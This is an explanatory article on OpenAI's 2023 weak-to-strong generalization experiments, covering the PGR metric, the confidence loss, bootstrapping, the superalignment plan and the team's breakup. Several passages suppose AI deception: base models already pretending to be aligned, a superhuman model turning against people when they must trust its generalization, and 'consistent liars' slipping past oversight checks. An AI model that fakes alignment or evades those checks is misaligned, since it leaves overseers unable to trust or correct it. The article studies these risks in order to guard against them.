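# Optimistic and pessimistic readings of the 2023 weak-to-strong generalization results

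## What was the 2023 experiment, and what was it meant to model?

On 14 December 2023 OpenAI published an experiment in which it trained large language models on answers from much smaller ones, including many that were wrong. The large models still became more accurate than the small ones, though less accurate than if they had been trained on correct answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase in its title to mean a strong model performing better than the weak supervisor that labelled its training data.

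The experiment modeled a problem that nobody could study directly. People train today's AI systems partly by judging their outputs, and it is unclear how that could work for a system much smarter than its judges. OpenAI calls this problem superalignment; "alignment" usually means getting AI systems to do what people intend. In the experiment, a small language model stands in for the human judges.

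### Where the human judges come in

Developers build a language model in stages. They first train a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, which produces a base model. A base model has learned a lot about the world, but it continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base model Llama 3.1 405B gave the right name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and some facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

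Those later stages are forms of fine-tuning, in which developers keep adjusting the base model with a much smaller, chosen set of examples. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this to GPT-3 with 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce similar answers. The contractors then ranked several model answers to the same request, and the researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and the researchers trained the language model to produce answers with higher scores. The contractors preferred the output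 of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Lambert describes RLHF as now just one of several components of this later training, alongside methods that reward a model for answers whose correctness can be verified, as in mathematics. But developers still rely on human preferences for qualities that are hard to check this way, and a reward model built from those preferences is only as informative as the people who expressed them.

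Human raters can judge short outputs. Burns (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk given days before the paper came out, used the example of a coding assistant that writes a few lines to double a number. Anyone who reads code can see that an input of two gives four, and whether that is what the user asked for. In the paper's example, a superhuman assistant writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human rater can't tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. If the rater scores the code anyway, the score will depend on what looks right, and training will push the model towards looking right.

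### The team and its plan

OpenAI set up a team to work on this in July 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) named Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, as the team's leaders and gave them four years to solve the core technical problems. The company also promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It said that it had no way to steer a superintelligent system and that it expected existing techniques, including RLHF, to fail at that scale.

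The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good as a human at alignment research, and run it on a very large amount of computing power to work out how to align its more capable successors. People themselves would only have to align the automated researcher. Burns and colleagues thought RLHF was unlikely to be enough even for that, because a model able to automate such research would probably already exceed humans in important ways. They offered weak-to-strong techniques as one possible way to help align it.

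Researchers had two broad approaches to supervising a model with judges weaker than it. Scalable oversight strengthens the judge, for example by giving the human rater an AI critic that points out flaws. The other approach leaves the judge unchanged and studies generalization, meaning how a model trained on cases people can judge behaves on cases they can't. In episode 24 of the AXRP podcast, on the new team (Filan, 2023), Leike said he had originally planned to avoid relying on generalization to unfamiliar kinds of task, because neural networks do it poorly and nobody understands it well. Sutskever had been asking what would follow if people did understand it. By the summer of 2023, Collin Burns was leading a small effort to find out. The group was sorting existing datasets into easy problems, defined as those a small model got right, and harder ones, then looking for ways to raise a large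 model's accuracy on the whole set. The December experiment grew out of this work.

The team lasted less than a year. It had about 20 people in July 2023, and both leaders left in May 2024. Axios reported in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) that, according to the company, other research groups would absorb the work. Half a dozen sources told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, that the team never received anything close to the promised 20% and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips.

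### Three training runs

Superalignment could not be tested directly in 2023 because no broadly superhuman model existed, and even if one had, nobody would have had the correct answers to grade it against. Earlier work had mostly either treated the problem in theory or studied people supervising models that they could still understand. Burns and colleagues kept the difference in ability between supervisor and supervised but made both less capable. A small model stood in for the humans and a large model stood in for the superhuman AI. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could grade both models.

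For each task they did the following:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels. This is the **weak supervisor**. They then had it label a fresh set of examples that it had not trained on, and it got some of them wrong.
2. They fine-tuned a large base model on the small model's labels. This is the **strong student**. It never saw a correct label except where the supervisor happened to be right.
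3. They fine-tuned the same large base model, starting again from scratch, on correct labels. Its performance is the **strong ceiling**, a rough measure of what the large model can do on the task when properly taught.

All three then sat the same test, marked against the correct answers.

A "label" here is usually a judgment on a yes-or-no question. Most of the tasks came from 22 public datasets of language questions, which the researchers converted to this form, for example by asking whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. They split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on the first half, and had it label the second half for the student. These labels were probabilities, so the supervisor could mark an answer as 70% likely to be correct. The other two tasks were finding the best move in chess puzzles and predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people had preferred.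 Predicting preferences is the reward-model step of RLHF, with a small model in place of the human raters.

The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. In the paper, a "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small member of this family with roughly the ability of GPT-2, not the 2019 model itself. The students were base models. Using finished chatbots would have weakened the analogy, because they would already carry the effects of the competent human supervision that the experiment is supposed to do without.

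The third run has no counterpart in the situation the experiment models. People supervising a superhuman model would have no correct labels for the hardest tasks, so they could not train a ceiling model or measure how far their own model fell short of it. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to evaluate the student, but a method that needed them to train the student would not have counted as a solution.

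The experiment is easy to repeat and gives results quickly, because it works with any pair of models on any task that has an answer key and needs no human raters. Burns and colleagues thought the analogy was weak in two places. A superhuman model might be much better at copying human errors than their student models were at copying a small model's errors, and the students had already read plenty of human-level text on the subjects being tested.

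The experiment used yes-or-no questions because developers hope to build a model that makes this kind of judgment. If weak supervision could bring out everything a superhuman model can tell about whether some code is dangerous, or whether a statement is true, developers would have a superhuman safety classifier or reward model. They could use it in place of human raters to train other systems.

### The measure: performance gap recovered

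Raw accuracy is hard to compare across tasks, because some are easy for every model and some are hard for all of them. Burns and colleagues therefore report where the student lands between its supervisor and its ceiling. They call this the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 75%, and the ceiling model, which was trained on correct labels, 90%. The student closed 15 points of the 30-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling model, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

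PGR depends on the ceiling as much as on the student. If the ceiling in the example had been 80%, the same student, still scoring 75%, would have had a PGR of 0.75. PGR is also sensitive to small changes in student accuracy when the supervisor and ceiling are close together. With a supervisor at 88% and a ceiling at 90%, one percentage point changes PGR by 0.5. PGR measures the share of the gap recovered, not the share of questions answered correctly. At a PGR of 0.5, the student in the example gets 25 questions in 100 wrong, while the ceiling model gets 10 wrong.

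Both the design and the measure have remained in use since the team disbanded. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a study that also pairs a weak teacher with a strong base model and scores the result by PGR. It justifies this design with the same worry about millions of lines of code that people can't parse.

### Why the outcome was not obvious

In ordinary teacher-student training, the teacher is usually more capable than the student, but here the student is far more capable, and the training pulls it towards the teacher's level. The second run rewards the student only for matching the supervisor's labels, so a correct answer counts against it wherever the supervisor has made a mistake. A large model has more than enough capacity to learn a small model's habits, including its mistakes. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain training on the weak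 labels should produce a perfect copy of the supervisor, with a PGR of zero.

The argument for expecting a better result is that a base model trained on a vast amount of scientific text may well already represent internally whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. If so, the weak labels only have to indicate which of the many things the model could report is wanted, and labels that are right more often than not might be enough for that. Researchers use the term elicitation for getting a model to use an ability it already has, as opposed to teaching it a new one. On this view, the large model could more easily learn to report whether an answer is correct than to predict what a much smaller model would report.

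Which of these happens should depend partly on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. If the errors are random, a student with enough data will tend to average them out. If they follow a pattern, such as marking long answers as correct, the student may well learn the pattern. A small model's real errors could plausibly be a mixture of both, in proportions that would be hard to predict.

Burns put the question to the audience in that December talk before showing any results, and at least one person seems to have guessed that the large model would get worse. Burns described conflicting intuitions, because deep learning has often generalized better than anyone had reason to expect but has also failed in many strange ways. In the team's experiments, the students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting but fell short of the ceiling, by an amount that varied a good deal from task to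 task.

The experiment closed part of the gap, and researchers disagree about what that means. Some see a promising start on a problem that had seemed impossible to study experimentally. Others focus on the part of the gap that remained and conclude that most of the work is still to be done. Still others doubt that a small model teaching a large one is similar enough to people supervising a superintelligence for the results to be much evidence either way.

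## How much of the gap did the strong models recover, and how?

How much of the gap the strong models recovered depended heavily on the task. Burns and colleagues first trained each strong student on the weak labels with no added technique, which they call naive fine-tuning. These students recovered between a fifth and more than half of the gap between supervisor and ceiling on the language questions, between almost nothing and more than 40% in chess, and about a tenth when predicting which ChatGPT response people preferred. The researchers then found three ways to recover more, each of which helped mainly in one setting.

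### What counts as a GPT-2-level model

The 2024 conference version of the paper plots model sizes as fractions of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-4. Burns and colleagues used supervisors pretrained with between a ten-millionth and a tenth of that amount, and students up to GPT-4 itself.

Every model in the series shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and "GPT-2-level" describes only a model's ability. A rule of thumb from EleutherAI, a research group that later repeated the experiment on openly available models, gives a rough estimate of such a model's size. Compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters if developers train bigger models on proportionally more text. If GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters, as EleutherAI guesses, a model with a ten-millionth of its compute would have around 600 million. OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 came in several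 sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, so the label seems fair.

### Naive fine-tuning

The 22 language datasets cover subjects such as ethics, common sense, sentiment, and whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers balanced them so that guessing would score 50%. In a February 2024 talk, Burns and colleagues gave an example in which the GPT-2-level supervisor scored about 62% and GPT-4 trained on correct labels scored about 90%. The supervisor beat guessing by about 12 points, and the student had a gap of about 28 points to recover.

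Naive fine-tuning worked best on language tasks. PGR was above 20% even when a very weak supervisor trained a student with many orders of magnitude more compute, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. PGR rose with the size of the supervisor. With the supervisor held fixed, it also rose with the size of the student, even though larger students generally have a higher ceiling.

Burns and colleagues give two different figures for what sounds like the same pair of models. In the introduction, they report that GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervises it. Later they report a median of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Perhaps "GPT-2-level" includes some supervisors above the smallest one, but the often-quoted "half" is still about twice the median they measured for the widest gap between supervisor and student.

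These figures are medians, and results varied a lot between datasets. The researchers replaced the dataset names with numbers in their plots for confidentiality, so outside readers can't tell whether the four ethics datasets were among those with good results.

In the chess test, the model had to write out a move rather than answer yes or no. The researchers trained each supervisor on 50,000 puzzles, used its top choice of move to label another 50,000 for the student, and tested on 5,000 more. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. It rose as the supervisors got bigger, and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size.

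With a fixed supervisor, PGR in chess fell as the student grew, whereas in language it rose. The chess students' accuracy levelled off while their ceilings kept rising. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles and all its students solve 30%. A student with a ceiling of 40% has recovered half of its gap, but a larger student with a ceiling of 70% has recovered only a fifth.

All the base models had seen chess games in pretraining, so they could already solve some puzzles. In some cases, a student taught by a much weaker supervisor solved fewer puzzles than the same base model with no fine-tuning. PGR doesn't measure this drop, because it compares the student with its supervisor and its ceiling, not with the base model.

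Reward modeling had the worst results. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the student was not much larger than the supervisor. The plot of reward-modeling accuracies runs only from 60% to 72%, so the whole gap is at most 12 points, and a student with a PGR of 10% beats its supervisor by only about one correct prediction in a hundred. This is also the task closest to how developers train chatbots, and Burns and colleagues said in the talk that they did not really understand why it went worse than the others.

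### The confidence loss

The confidence loss reduces the penalty for disagreeing with the supervisor, by making the student's own prediction part of the training target. For a yes-or-no question x, Burns and colleagues define it as:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is yes and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. The term f̂(x) is the student's own prediction rounded to a flat yes (1) or no (0). CE stands for cross-entropy, the usual penalty in this kind of training, which is smallest when the student's probability equals the target. The weight α sets how much the student's rounded prediction counts, and at α = 0 the formula reduces to naive fine-tuning. The two terms are equivalent to a single penalty with a blended target:

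target = (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂(x)

Suppose the proposed answer to a science question is correct. The supervisor assigns it a 30% chance of being correct, while the student, partway through training, assigns it 80%. Naive fine-tuning uses the supervisor's 30% as the target, so it pushes the student's estimate down from 80% and, if training continues long enough, below 50%, at which point the student classifies the answer as incorrect.

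If α is 0.75 and the student's 80% is rounded up to 1, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, and training slightly raises the student's confidence. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.65, so the student becomes less confident but keeps the right answer.

The formula does not depend on which model is right. If the proposed answer had been wrong, the same probabilities would have produced the same target of 0.825, and the loss would have helped preserve the student's mistake despite the supervisor's correct label. The method therefore helps only if the student is right more often than the supervisor when they disagree. This should be more likely when the student is much more capable, which is consistent with the results. The confidence loss helped most when the capability gap was large and did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning for the smaller students.

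The researchers raised α steadily from zero over the first 20% of training, to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The student therefore learned only from the weak labels at the start, which matters because a base model's first predictions may have little to do with the task.

Once α passes 0.5, the training target for an example always falls on the same side of 50% as the student's rounded prediction, whatever the weak label is. For the largest students, this happens about 13% of the way through training. After that, the weak label can still lower the student's confidence on that question, and weak labels on other questions can still change its answer indirectly. But the weak labels probably have much of their influence early in training.

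Burns and colleagues set the cutoff for rounding separately for each batch of examples, so that exactly half of the student's predictions in the batch count as yes. In a batch of 32, if the student gives 20 examples a probability above 50%, the four lowest of those 20 still count as no. With a fixed cutoff such as 50%, training could drift towards a student that confidently answers yes to everything, because its rounded predictions would then always match its answers.

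This adjustment assumes that about half the correct answers are yes, which was true because the researchers had balanced the datasets. For unbalanced tasks, they suggest estimating the proportion of yes answers from the weak labels. The adjustment made little difference for most datasets and model pairs, but a significant one in a few cases. It is practical only when there are few possible answers, so it is hard to apply to chess moves or written text.

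With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In the example with a supervisor at 62% and a ceiling at 90%, a PGR of 25% would put the student at 69%, and a PGR of 80% would put it at about 84%. On many of the datasets, the student recovered nearly the whole gap. Burns and colleagues reported in their December 2023 preview that the gains were large on about three quarters of the tasks. In February, they said the loss had made results worse on two or three of the 22 tasks. Those tended to be datasets where larger models did not reliably do better even when trained on correct labels.

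The jump to 80% is unlikely to be just a product of tuning, because Burns and colleagues chose their methods' settings on smaller models and eight of the datasets, without using GPT-4 or most of the tasks. Model size may matter, however. EleutherAI tried the confidence loss on an 8-billion-parameter student and found it better than naive training on 16 of 21 datasets, a result that was not statistically significant. The method remains a point of comparison, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still describes both PGR and the confidence loss as background.

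### What "close to GPT-3.5-level" means

The paper's best-known claim is that GPT-4, supervised by a GPT-2-level model, reached close to GPT-3.5-level performance on the language tasks. Burns and colleagues are a little more cautious in the summary on OpenAI's website, where they place its performance "somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5."

The released GPT-3.5 was not in the experiment, so the comparison has to be with a model of about that ability from the GPT-4 family. A natural method is to find the model size that matches the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the student scores 84%, and a smaller model in the family also scores 84% after training on correct labels, then weak supervision has brought out of GPT-4 about what that smaller model could do.

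The claim covers accuracy on yes-or-no language questions. It does not mean that a GPT-2-level model can turn GPT-4 into an assistant as useful as the 2022 ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. Reward modeling came closest to testing that, and the confidence loss did not help there.

### Bootstrapping

OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher relied on bootstrapping, in which each aligned model helps align a smarter one. Researchers had discussed this idea for years, mostly in the abstract. The weak-to-strong setup let them try a small version of it.

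Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping mainly in chess, where naive fine-tuning worked well when the gap between supervisor and student was small and badly when it was large. They put two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the final student. The supervisor labelled puzzles for the first intermediate model, which then labelled a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles for the second. The second labelled another fresh set for the final student.

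A hypothetical example shows why this can help. Four models would solve 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the puzzles if trained on correct answers. If the smallest teaches the largest directly with a PGR of 5%, the largest reaches 23%. If each model instead teaches the next larger one with a PGR of 30% at each step, the second reaches 26%, the third about 36% and the largest about 49%.

Bootstrapping raised PGR in chess, especially for the larger students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of flattening out. In preliminary experiments, it brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none in reward modeling.

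Burns and colleagues suggest that this is because PGR fell with distance only in chess. In the other two settings it stayed roughly constant or rose, so short steps had no advantage. This is probably not the whole explanation. A chain should help somewhat even if PGR is the same at every distance, because each new teacher is better than the original supervisor. Perhaps the intermediate models also make mistakes that the next student copies easily. In reward modeling, the expected gain would be at most about one percentage point of accuracy, which would be easy to miss.

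### Generative fine-tuning

Neither of these methods helped with reward modeling, so the researchers tried changing the student before it saw any weak labels. They thought a base model might not clearly represent the difference between better and worse chatbot responses, since it had learned to predict text in general. If so, further training on the relevant kind of text might make the difference clearer. This idea had some precedent in earlier work, where a model trained only to predict the text of online reviews came to represent whether a review was positive or negative.

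In an extra step they call generative fine-tuning, Burns and colleagues trained the base model to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations in the reward-modeling dataset, including all the candidate responses, good and bad, but without the human preferences. They then fine-tuned the model on the weak supervisor's labels as before. The extra step uses no correct labels, but some of the responses came from people or from stronger models, so the student may have learned something about good responses that a weak supervisor could not have taught it.

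The step also improved models trained on correct labels, which raised the ceiling. Comparing the new students with the old ceiling would have exaggerated the gain, so the researchers gave the ceiling models the same extra training. Even against this higher ceiling, PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points, from about 10% to roughly 20 to 30%.

PGR reached 30 to 40% only when the researchers combined generative fine-tuning with a form of early stopping that they call cheating. During training, a student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. The researchers tested the student against the correct answers throughout and counted its best score instead of its last. The 30 to 40% is therefore an estimate of what a better stopping rule might achieve, and listing it beside the other results would wrongly suggest that weak supervision alone achieved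 it.

### No method worked everywhere

| Method | Language tasks | Chess | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | PGR above 20%, often above 50% for the largest students | Near zero to above 40% | About 10%, almost never above 20% |
| Confidence loss | **About 25% to nearly 80%** across the widest gap | No result reported | No help |
| Bootstrapping | Small gain | **Clear gain**, largest for big students | No gain |
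| Generative fine-tuning | No result reported | No result reported | **Gain of 10 to 20 points** |

The bold entries mark the best method in each setting. Burns and colleagues present all three methods as proofs of concept, to show that simple changes can substantially improve generalization. Choosing among them is a problem, though, because the researchers needed correct answers to see which method suited which task, and the wrong choice could fail to improve results or even make them worse.

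Many of the methods described in the paper's appendix helped little or not at all. Several were meant to deal with the small supervisor's wrong labels, which are much harder to filter out than random errors. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5 to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70 to 80% accurate. A training penalty designed to tolerate wrong labels did not improve on the ordinary one, and neither did adding random noise to the labels.

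Another group of methods limited how far fine-tuning could change the student, to try to preserve what it had learned in pretraining. The researchers tried stronger weight decay and dropout, two standard restraints, and LoRA, which allows only a restricted kind of update to each layer. They also trained a simple classifier on top of the frozen model before fine-tuning the rest, and averaged the model's parameters during training. None of these methods produced a significant improvement.

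They also had the student model rephrase each question and penalized it for answering the two versions differently, but this didn't work on the datasets they tried either. Putting a few weakly labelled examples in the prompt was competitive with fine-tuning only for the largest models.

Other ways of encouraging confidence did somewhat better. One pushed the student's probabilities away from 50%. It looked useful in quick tests that trained only a classifier on top of a frozen model, but it generally did worse in full fine-tuning than the main confidence loss. Another multiplied the supervisor's and student's probabilities together to make a new target. It beat naive fine-tuning on two language tasks but fell well short of the main confidence loss.

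On the language tasks, relying on the student's own predictions worked better than restraining the student or cleaning up the labels. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments were preliminary and the researchers did not fully tune each method. They also note that restraining the student might matter more if it could fit the weak labels well, which their students were surprisingly bad at.

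## Why did the authors and others find the results encouraging?

Burns and colleagues called their results "highly encouraging" and warned in the same paper that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They thought they had found a way to make progress on this problem by experiment, though they did not yet recommend using any of their methods in practice.

They never set the argument out as a list, but it runs roughly like this:

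1. A strong pretrained model already knows a great deal about the tasks people would want to supervise, such as judging whether code is safe.
2. The supervisor therefore doesn't have to teach the task, only to get the model to report what it knows.
3. Strong students did beat their weak supervisors in nearly every setting, with no added technique.
4. Simple methods recovered much more of the gap, at least on some tasks.
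5. So researchers can now work by trial and error on a problem that they had previously studied mainly in theory.

The experiments can't directly show that a superhuman model would have learned what its supervisors need to ask about. The conclusion that the problem is now open to experiment is also fairly modest, since someone could accept it and still expect every method in the paper to fail on a superhuman model.

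### What the strong model already knows

The paper's case for the first premise is mostly intuitive. Burns and colleagues reason that if a model can write complicated code, it should also know whether that code does what the user asked. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a coauthor, likewise wrote in a post on the day of publication that superhuman systems should "know" whether they are acting safely, and that the question is whether weak supervision can "summon" that knowledge. In the February 2024 talk, Burns similarly said that a model that is actively deceiving someone should know it is doing so, and that people only need to get it to tell them.

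An audience member at that talk objected that a weak teacher must eventually run out of useful feedback to give a stronger student. Pavel Izmailov, who gave the talk with Burns, disagreed. He thought a superhuman model should come out of pretraining with a good understanding of what leads to harm or what makes code unsafe, and that humans' role is to extract it. He accepted that human labels might leave some ambiguity about what counts as harmful, but hoped the important concepts would be clear enough for imperfect labels to pick out.

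Labels that would be poor for teaching a student that knew nothing can still help extract what a student already knows. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 60% right. If the student already represents which answers are correct, that representation matches about 600 of the labels, while some unrelated property of the questions matches about 500. Chance would rarely move the second number by more than about 30, so the labels are easily good enough to tell the two apart. But the supervisor's own way of judging matches all 1,000 labels, so extraction works only if the student finds the correct answers easier to learn than the supervisor's habits.

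Burns and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to test how easily they could recover the correct answers from inside the strong model. A probe trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, and fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels averaged 82%. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%. Training on faulty labels had made the correct answers easier to recover, and the probe did noticeably better than the naively fine-tuned student itself. This is good evidence, and more direct than the accuracy scores, that the student's internal activity contained more information about the correct answers than its outputs showed. The probe still needs correct labels, so it is not a method for supervising superhuman models.

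The authors also hoped to use more than labels to identify the right generalization. They expected it to have properties that researchers could check without an answer key. It should disagree with the supervisor where the supervisor is wrong, come naturally to the model without large changes, and give consistent answers to related questions. In the December 2023 preview, an audience member asked how anyone would know that a model had generalized as its human labelers intended. Burns suggested measuring how many ways of generalizing would fit the same labels. If several fit but make very different predictions on new questions, people should not trust any one of them. Burns described this as mostly future work.

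### An invitation to other researchers

Much of the enthusiasm came from how easily others could join the research. In the preview talk, Burns described "signs of life" in the results and said that alignment now felt more like a normal machine learning problem than probably ever before. The experiments needed little computing power, and researchers with no background in alignment could contribute immediately. Burns also thought outsiders could do much better than the OpenAI team, which had tried only a few of the ideas from related fields.

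In February, Burns compared the work with the history of RLHF. OpenAI's alignment team helped develop RLHF as a research idea in 2017, and within a few years the company depended on it for all its models. The hope was to repeat this with weak-to-strong methods. The history is encouraging because it shows how fast an alignment technique can mature. But developers could check whether RLHF worked by reading what the models wrote, and they would lose that check on the tasks weak-to-strong methods are meant for.

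Burns and colleagues proposed a test of practical progress. They asked whether researchers could get GPT-4 to follow instructions well using only GPT-3-level supervision, with no humans involved. Doing so would make alignment cheaper immediately. If weak-to-strong findings never became useful with current models, the authors would take that as evidence they were on the wrong track. They added that a method's usefulness today would not be enough to show that it works on superintelligence.

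OpenAI backed the invitation with code and money. Burns had announced more than $2 million in prizes for the best follow-up work and $7 million in grants. OpenAI later dropped the prizes and moved the money into a $10 million grants program, which it ran with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The program, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers, and one-year $150,000 fellowships to graduate students. OpenAI required no previous work on alignment and put weak-to-strong generalization first among the topics it wanted to fund.

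Applications closed in February 2024, and Burns said there were many thousands. The program also covered interpretability, scalable oversight and several other topics, so the number of applications shows interest in aligning superhuman AI generally more than confidence in this result. ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, selected the paper for an oral presentation, which is a clearer sign of how other researchers received it.

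### The plan behind the experiment

OpenAI planned to align an automated alignment researcher and have it work out how to align smarter systems. The paper's last appendix describes weak-to-strong generalization as one of several techniques for aligning that first model. Developers would then check the model with the best available tools, such as red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behavior) and interpretability (examining its internal workings), before setting it to work.

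Burns and colleagues suggest that developers might try to elicit from a superhuman model whether an action endangers people, whether a statement is true, whether a behavior follows the user's instructions, and whether code has security holes or backdoors. Ideally, developers would elicit several related concepts and check that the answers agree.

How good the elicited judgment has to be depends on how developers use it. The most ambitious use, as a reward model for training other systems, is demanding because a model trained to score highly will tend to find whatever mistakes the reward model makes. At the other extreme, people could use it as an oracle and ask it questions by hand. Even if it were sometimes wrong, it might still help them find a more robust solution.

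Burns and colleagues list six assumptions that the plan relies on, besides the similarity between their experiment and the real problem:

- Base models will be highly intelligent but won't have long-term goals, so they won't already be pretending to be aligned when people start to fine-tune them.
- The concepts that people elicit will hold up when other models train against them, or the plan will need so little of this training that it doesn't matter.
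- A superhuman model will have some concept, such as honesty, that comes naturally to it and that extends to unfamiliar cases in a way people would endorse if they understood everything the model does.
- AI will improve gradually enough that somewhat superhuman models are around for long enough to finish the work before superintelligence arrives.
- The first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman.
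- Nobody will have to settle the philosophy of human values before aligning an automated researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe.

The authors say that the list is incomplete and that they don't consider these assumptions valid by default. They give no probabilities, but the plan as written needs all six. If each independently had an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all six held would be only about a quarter. The assumptions are surely not independent, and researchers could change the plan if one failed. Still, a high PGR on question-answering datasets is relevant to very few of them, mainly the one about natural concepts.

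### Four orders of magnitude

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, Jan Leike (2023) tried to estimate how far the methods would have to reach. He measured the distance in effective pretraining compute, which counts improvements in algorithms as well as raw computing power. By his estimate, the moderately superhuman models that the team wanted to align would be less than about four orders of magnitude beyond human level, and superintelligence would be more than ten. The pairs of models in the experiment were up to about seven orders of magnitude apart.

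Leike then gave a rough account of how people might cover the four:

| Source | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Naive weak-to-strong generalization | 1 |
| Judging work being easier than producing it | 1 to 2 |
| Scalable oversight or other techniques | the remaining 1 to 2 |

Some evidence supports the middle row. In OpenAI's earlier work on instruction-following, the contractors could judge answers from models about two to three orders of magnitude beyond those that wrote as well as they did. Leike also gave the paper itself as an example. He probably wouldn't have thought of weak-to-strong generalization, but once Burns proposed it, he could quickly see it was worth pursuing.

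Leike doesn't derive the figure in the first row, but PGR can be roughly converted into orders of magnitude of compute. If performance rises by the same amount with each order of magnitude, PGR is the share of those orders of magnitude that the student recovers. Recovering one out of four then requires a PGR of 25%, which naive fine-tuning reached on the typical language task, even across the widest gap. In reward modeling, PGR was about 10%, which would equal only 0.4 of an order of magnitude and leave other techniques with 1.6 to 2.6 to cover. Performance doesn't really rise this evenly, but Leike's figure looks optimistic for reward modeling, the task that matters most to the plan.

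Leike called the estimate of four orders of magnitude an educated guess with sizeable error bars, and said it might be too low because models have different strengths from people. GPT-4 would have beaten anyone at a trivia quiz but lost to most educated people at arithmetic. A model that outperforms human alignment researchers at every part of their job may therefore be far ahead of them at most parts, and so more than four orders of magnitude away.

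### Reservations about relying on generalization

Leike was also uneasy about the method itself, writing, "Personally I am not a fan." When developers use weak-to-strong generalization on questions that nobody can check, they take what he called a "leap of faith" that the model will generalize there as it did elsewhere. They might have plenty of evidence from other settings and be able to check a few cases at great expense. But a superhuman model would probably understand when they were taking the leap, and Leike thought this would be a natural moment for it to turn against them.

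He preferred to combine the method with scalable oversight, and his post gives eight ways to do so. In one, AI assistants help people compare a model's answers, and developers then use the best weak-to-strong technique to train their most powerful model on these comparisons. The resulting reward model learns from better labels than people could have given unaided. Another uses debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides and a person decides who won. Developers would train a strong model on these verdicts to judge new debates.

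A third combination uses weak-to-strong generalization only for evaluation, not in the main training. Developers train their best model with scalable oversight, then evaluate it with a separate reward model trained on human labels using weak-to-strong methods. If the two models disagree, people know to look more closely. The method doesn't need to be nearly as reliable in this role, because a mistake in the evaluating model would not automatically become part of the model it evaluates.

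Leike saw this as one of many possible consistency checks. People could also ask a model the same question in different ways, compare its behavior on a whole task with its behavior on the parts, or compare its claims with what interpretability shows about its internals. A model that passed every check would be either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar". Each new check makes consistent lying harder, and Leike hoped that enough checks would make it too hard for the best models of the time.

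Most of these combinations need a strong reward model, and weak-to-strong generalization worked worst in reward modeling. Leike noted that the team had not yet studied how well such a reward model would hold up under optimization. Burns was less wary of relying on generalization, but he also wanted to use it together with scalable oversight. He thought scalable oversight might take people two-thirds of the way and generalization the rest, or generalization might go further and need oversight to validate the result.

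### After the team broke up

The researchers behind the result soon dispersed. By February 2024, when the Superalignment team had about 30 members, Izmailov had moved to a team working on reasoning. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May and reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people according to Fortune (2024). Leike joined Anthropic that month, and Fortune reported that he named weak-to-strong generalization, scalable oversight and automated alignment research as his new team's three subjects. By August, three more of the paper's authors, Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, had left OpenAI, according to Fortune.

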